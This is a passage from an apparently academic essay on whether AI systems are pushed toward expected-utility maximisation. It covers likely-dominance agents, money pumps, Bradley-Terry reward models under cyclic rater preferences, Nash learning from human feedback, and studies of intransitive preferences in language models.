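We could excuse an agent that follows likely dominance in the same way. If it pays 1.5 to get back the act it started with, perhaps it enjoys that series of trades. We call the trades a mistake because we assume that the agent cares only about how much money it has at the end. So the claim that an AI system will maximize expected utility is informative only if we also know roughly what the system cares about.

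Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior fits some utility function, but argues that coherence still makes a difference. In one of her examples, a digital assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change its behavior, even though an observer could explain its choices by supposing that it likes agreeing to offers.

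Grace's reply works for systems that have something like preferences inside them, separate from their behavior. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to resolve their conflict and drive off.

### What would change a likely-dominance agent

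Grace describes three ways coherence could affect AI systems. A system could reform itself, its makers could reform it, or more coherent rivals could outcompete it. She doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are, and she observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that a system will reform itself only if it can detect the problem, faces a serious enough risk of loss, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. An agent might well not treat the loss as a reason to change, because if it approved of every trade, it could conclude that the trades were worth the money.

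Whether a likely-dominance agent would want to change how it makes decisions depends on how far ahead it looks. Swapping g for f − 0.5 gains 0.5 with probability 2/3 and loses 2.5 with probability 1/3. An agent that expects only this one offer wants to remain the kind of agent that accepts it. But an agent might expect a hundred such offers, each depending on new and independent states, and compare the policy of accepting them all with the policy of refusing them all. Accepting them all yields a net gain only if the agent loses at most 16 of the trades, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand. Likely dominance therefore favors each trade on its own but strongly favors a policy of refusing them all. An agent that followed the rule, could plan that far ahead and could rewrite itself would choose to stop applying the rule to single trades.

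This supports Omohundro's prediction better than the money pump does, since it requires no adversary, only a long enough future. It also explains why the reform would naturally lead to expected payoff. Coherence alone would not, because the agent could also remove its cycles by comparing acts lexicographically, state by state in order of plausibility. That would be a smaller change for an agent that thinks in rankings, and Grace guesses that reformed systems will end up close to where they started, only less wasteful. But a lexicographic agent would also do badly over a hundred trades, because it accepts every trade that gains in the most likely state, however large the possible loss.

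Pressure from developers and rivals favours different agents depending on how success is measured. A firm might test trading programs in pairs for one day and keep the one that earned more. If both are offered the same swap, a program that accepts it beats one that refuses it with probability 2/3, so the firm's test selects for likely dominance. If the firm compared total earnings after a hundred days, the program that refuses would almost always win. Competition therefore doesn't always push AI systems toward expected utility, and it may push them away from it when developers rank systems by how often they beat a rival.

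### Who would exploit it

Bales breaks the argument for expected utility into three claims and rejects all of them. One is that every violation of the axioms makes an agent exploitable. This fails because there is no true money pump for continuity, although Bales, unlike Thornley, suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model behavior. Another is that knowing that AI systems maximize expected utility would be useful, which he rejects for the same reason as Shah. The third, that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable, matters most for likely dominance.

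To exploit a cycle, a trader must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the goods. Bales points out that such a trader usually has easier methods, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market. Making a system coherent also takes effort that its makers could use to teach it finance instead. Exact expected utility calculations become intractable when a system describes the world in fine detail. Bales concludes that full immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth the effort and computation it requires, though he expects some pressure toward expected utility in common situations and wherever exploitation is a serious danger.

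A trader can also profit from an agent that follows likely dominance in an easier way, without finding a cycle. The agent will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar with probability 0.51, so the trader makes an average of 48 cents per ticket. This doesn't count as exploitation in Bales's sense, because the ticket may win and the agent therefore isn't guaranteed to lose money. But any seller who asks a high price will discover the opportunity by accident.

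The agent's makers would probably notice these losses and teach it to consider the size of gains and losses. They might then have little reason to remove its remaining cycles. Suppose that a difference of d in a state now counts as d⁰·⁹, which is almost proportional to d. The agent will pay no more than about 51 cents for the ticket. In the three-state example, it still prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, but it accepts each swap only if the fee is below about 0.05, compared with 1 under likely dominance. It would lose so little through its cycles that Bales's doubts about full coherence seem right.

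A system with cyclic preferences may also object to removing the cycle. Bales imagines a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that trains a successor without the cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which by the first system's standards is paying to become worse off. This loss depends on which successor the system chooses. An expected utility maximizer is indifferent among f, g and h, so it would never pay to swap one for another.

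Bales also offers some evidence from institutions. The votes of a company board can form Condorcet's cycle, yet boards in fiercely competitive markets still decide by majority, so either nobody exploits their cycles or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. Omohundro had made the related point that when an agent with many components is irrational as a whole, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each rational.

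### Raters in place of states

AI developers use something like a board's vote to train language models. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The claim that most raters prefer answer A to answer B has the same form as a claim of likely dominance, with raters in place of states.

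Suppose someone asks whether to repair an old car. Answer A is a short verdict, B is a detailed comparison of costs, and C is a question about what the person needs the car for. Three raters rank the answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is Condorcet's cycle again.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

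1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

For this probability to be 2/3, r(A) must exceed r(B) by ln 2, or about 0.69. Likewise, r(B) must exceed r(C), and r(C) must exceed r(A), by the same amount. But the three differences must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, so no scores fit. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that no scores can fit a cycle of any kind, because an answer that scores higher than another must also score higher than everything below it.

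If the developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each answer has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. If they collect uneven numbers, the scores differ only because of the uneven sampling. With ten times as many comparisons between A and B as between the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. A language model trained on these scores would favor A, although two thirds of the raters prefer C to A. If the developers had instead collected the extra comparisons between B and C, the model would favor B.

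Training on these scores can depart from majority rule even when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but across the three pairs B gets seven votes, A gets six and C gets two. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by total votes, so B gets the highest score. B leads because all five raters prefer it to C, and without C, A would have scored highest.

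A model can fit the cycle if it does not reduce each answer to a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes the General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues as an attempt to do this. The model represents each answer by several numbers and calculates one answer's advantage over another from both sets, much as Fishburn's Φ depends on two outcomes at once. In a simple version, the answers are points on a circle, and A's advantage over B is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from A to B. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each has an advantage of 0.69 over the next, which is the value needed to fit the three raters' preferences.

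### Training toward an undefeated mixture

If preferences form a cycle, there is no best answer to train towards. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model towards the undefeated mixture that Fishburn proposed for cyclic preferences. A language model already produces a mixture of answers, because it can respond differently to the same prompt. For the three raters, the undefeated mixture gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each.

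A prompt has too many possible answers to list, so the method has to find the mixture by trial and error. The language model and a competing version of it each answer the prompt. A preference model trained on raters' comparisons estimates which answer the raters would prefer, without giving each answer a score. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

Simple training of this kind can go in circles. If the model mostly gives A, C wins most comparisons and becomes more common, then B starts to win, and then A again. One remedy is to average the model over the whole course of training. Another is to penalize it for moving far from its starting version. The penalty also helps keep the answers fluent, but it means the result is no longer exactly the undefeated mixture. Some later methods use only one version of the model. They sample several answers to the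 same prompt and reward each according to how many of the others it beats.

Someone who uses the trained model still receives a single answer. In the example with three raters, whichever answer that is, two of them would have preferred a different one. The mixture also inherits the main weakness of likely dominance. In the example with five raters, it always gives A, which two raters rank last, while nobody ranks B last. The votes would be the same even if A pleased the majority only slightly and deeply offended the other two. Bradley-Terry scores happen to favor B there, but they don't measure strength of preference either, because each vote only records which answer a rater chose.

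### Telling a cycle from noise

The trained models can also judge and choose, so we can ask whether their own preferences are transitive. If a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, there are several possible explanations.

| Explanation | If we repeat the questions | If we change the wording or order |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking with noise | the cycle comes and goes, and the majority choices are transitive | the same |
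| Several rankings that take turns | each round is transitive, but the majority choices may form a cycle | the same |
| Sensitivity to wording or order | the cycle returns | it changes or disappears |
| A stable cycle | the cycle returns | it returns |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes two influential 2025 studies that suggest different conclusions about these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues modelled language models' choices using a single utility for each option plus random noise. Xu and colleagues found that language models have non-transitive preferences when judging other models' answers, so the ranking of the judged models depends on which one is the baseline.

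In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three older models judged long answers to questions. Their judgments formed a cycle in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. A judge choosing at random would form a cycle in at least a quarter of cases, so all three models' judgments mostly followed an ordering. But the rates alone are consistent with any of the four explanations, since a few careless choices would be enough to produce them.

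### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by testing seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which were given random labels. Every model compared every pair several times, with four wordings and in both orders.

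If a single score plus independent noise explains the choices, a model that picks x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 80 percent of the time must pick x over z at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule by more than chance could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained significant in all of them when Chawla and colleagues compared only choices with the same wording and order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

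These results count against describing a model by one utility with the same kind of noise in every comparison. They don't show that cycles are common, because a model that picks x over z 60 percent of the time also breaks the rule, although its majority choices are transitive. GPT-OSS's choices do form a cycle. This cycle is the best candidate for a stable one, but to count as stable it would have to appear separately under each wording and order.

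Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several transitive rankings and switches between them, using one at a time. Such a mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. They also estimated how many rankings each model effectively uses. The following table omits one model because the estimate for its moral choices was unreliable.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
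|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| People | 2.6 | not tested |

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from the many authors and raters whose conflicting values went into the training. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but it can't explain why OLMo needs nearly five rankings for city populations, which have correct answers. The model may be imprecise about many cities, and the extra rankings may be absorbing its errors. The highest estimates are the least certain, because when Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

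### Moral choices without sampling noise

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, removed one source of noise by reading off the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer instead of asking the same question many times. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 on seven kinds of moral violation, including physical harm, disloyalty and violations of sanctity. The models chose the worse of two short stories about these violations. The stories came in six groups, from more to less severe, and each of the five models judged every group in two orders, which gives 60 sets of choices.

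| Explanation tested | Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | the more probable choice always follows the ranking | 36 of 60 |
| One reliable ranking | every choice follows the ranking with probability at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| Several rankings | some mixture of rankings yields exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

If a model chose randomly between seven options, its choices would all follow one ranking only about once in 400 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the 36 sets that followed one. But the other 24 sets contain cycles that can't be due to chance variation in the answers. GPT-5.2 came closest to having a single ranking. Its choices followed one in ten of its 12 sets, six of them reliably. DeepSeek's choices followed a ranking in nine sets, but never reliably.

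Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the particular cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Most of these cycles therefore belong in the row for wording and order, and they are little evidence of a stable cycle.

Averaging each model's probabilities over the 12 sets hid nearly all of this. In Wasson and colleagues' averages, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. A single utility function fitted to pooled choices may therefore describe the average accurately without describing any actual set of choices.

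The 13 sets that fit several rankings need not conflict with Chawla and colleagues' results, because the tests differ. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether several rankings fit exactly. A model that picks x over y and y over z with probability 0.9 each, but x over z with probability only 0.6, fails the exact test, because any mixture of rankings that matched the first two probabilities would put x above z at least 80 percent of the time. Several rankings can therefore predict a model's choices better than one ranking does without fitting them exactly. Wasson and colleagues also tested the models without letting them reason before they answered, and other studies have found that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason first.

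None of these experiments offered the models acts whose payoffs depend on the state, so they don't test likely dominance directly. They do suggest that a trader could take money from an agent whose preferences don't form a stable cycle. Suppose an agent chooses the way these models do, each swap costs it a cent, and the trader repeats each offer until the agent accepts. If the agent prefers each of three goods to the next with probability 2/3 in a cycle, it loses about 67 cents per hundred offers. If it instead ranks two goods but follows the ranking only 70 percent of the time, the trader can swap them back and forth, and the agent loses about 42 cents per hundred offers. If it follows the ranking 90 percent of the time, it loses 18 cents. Following a ranking more reliably would save such an agent more money than the absence of cycles alone.
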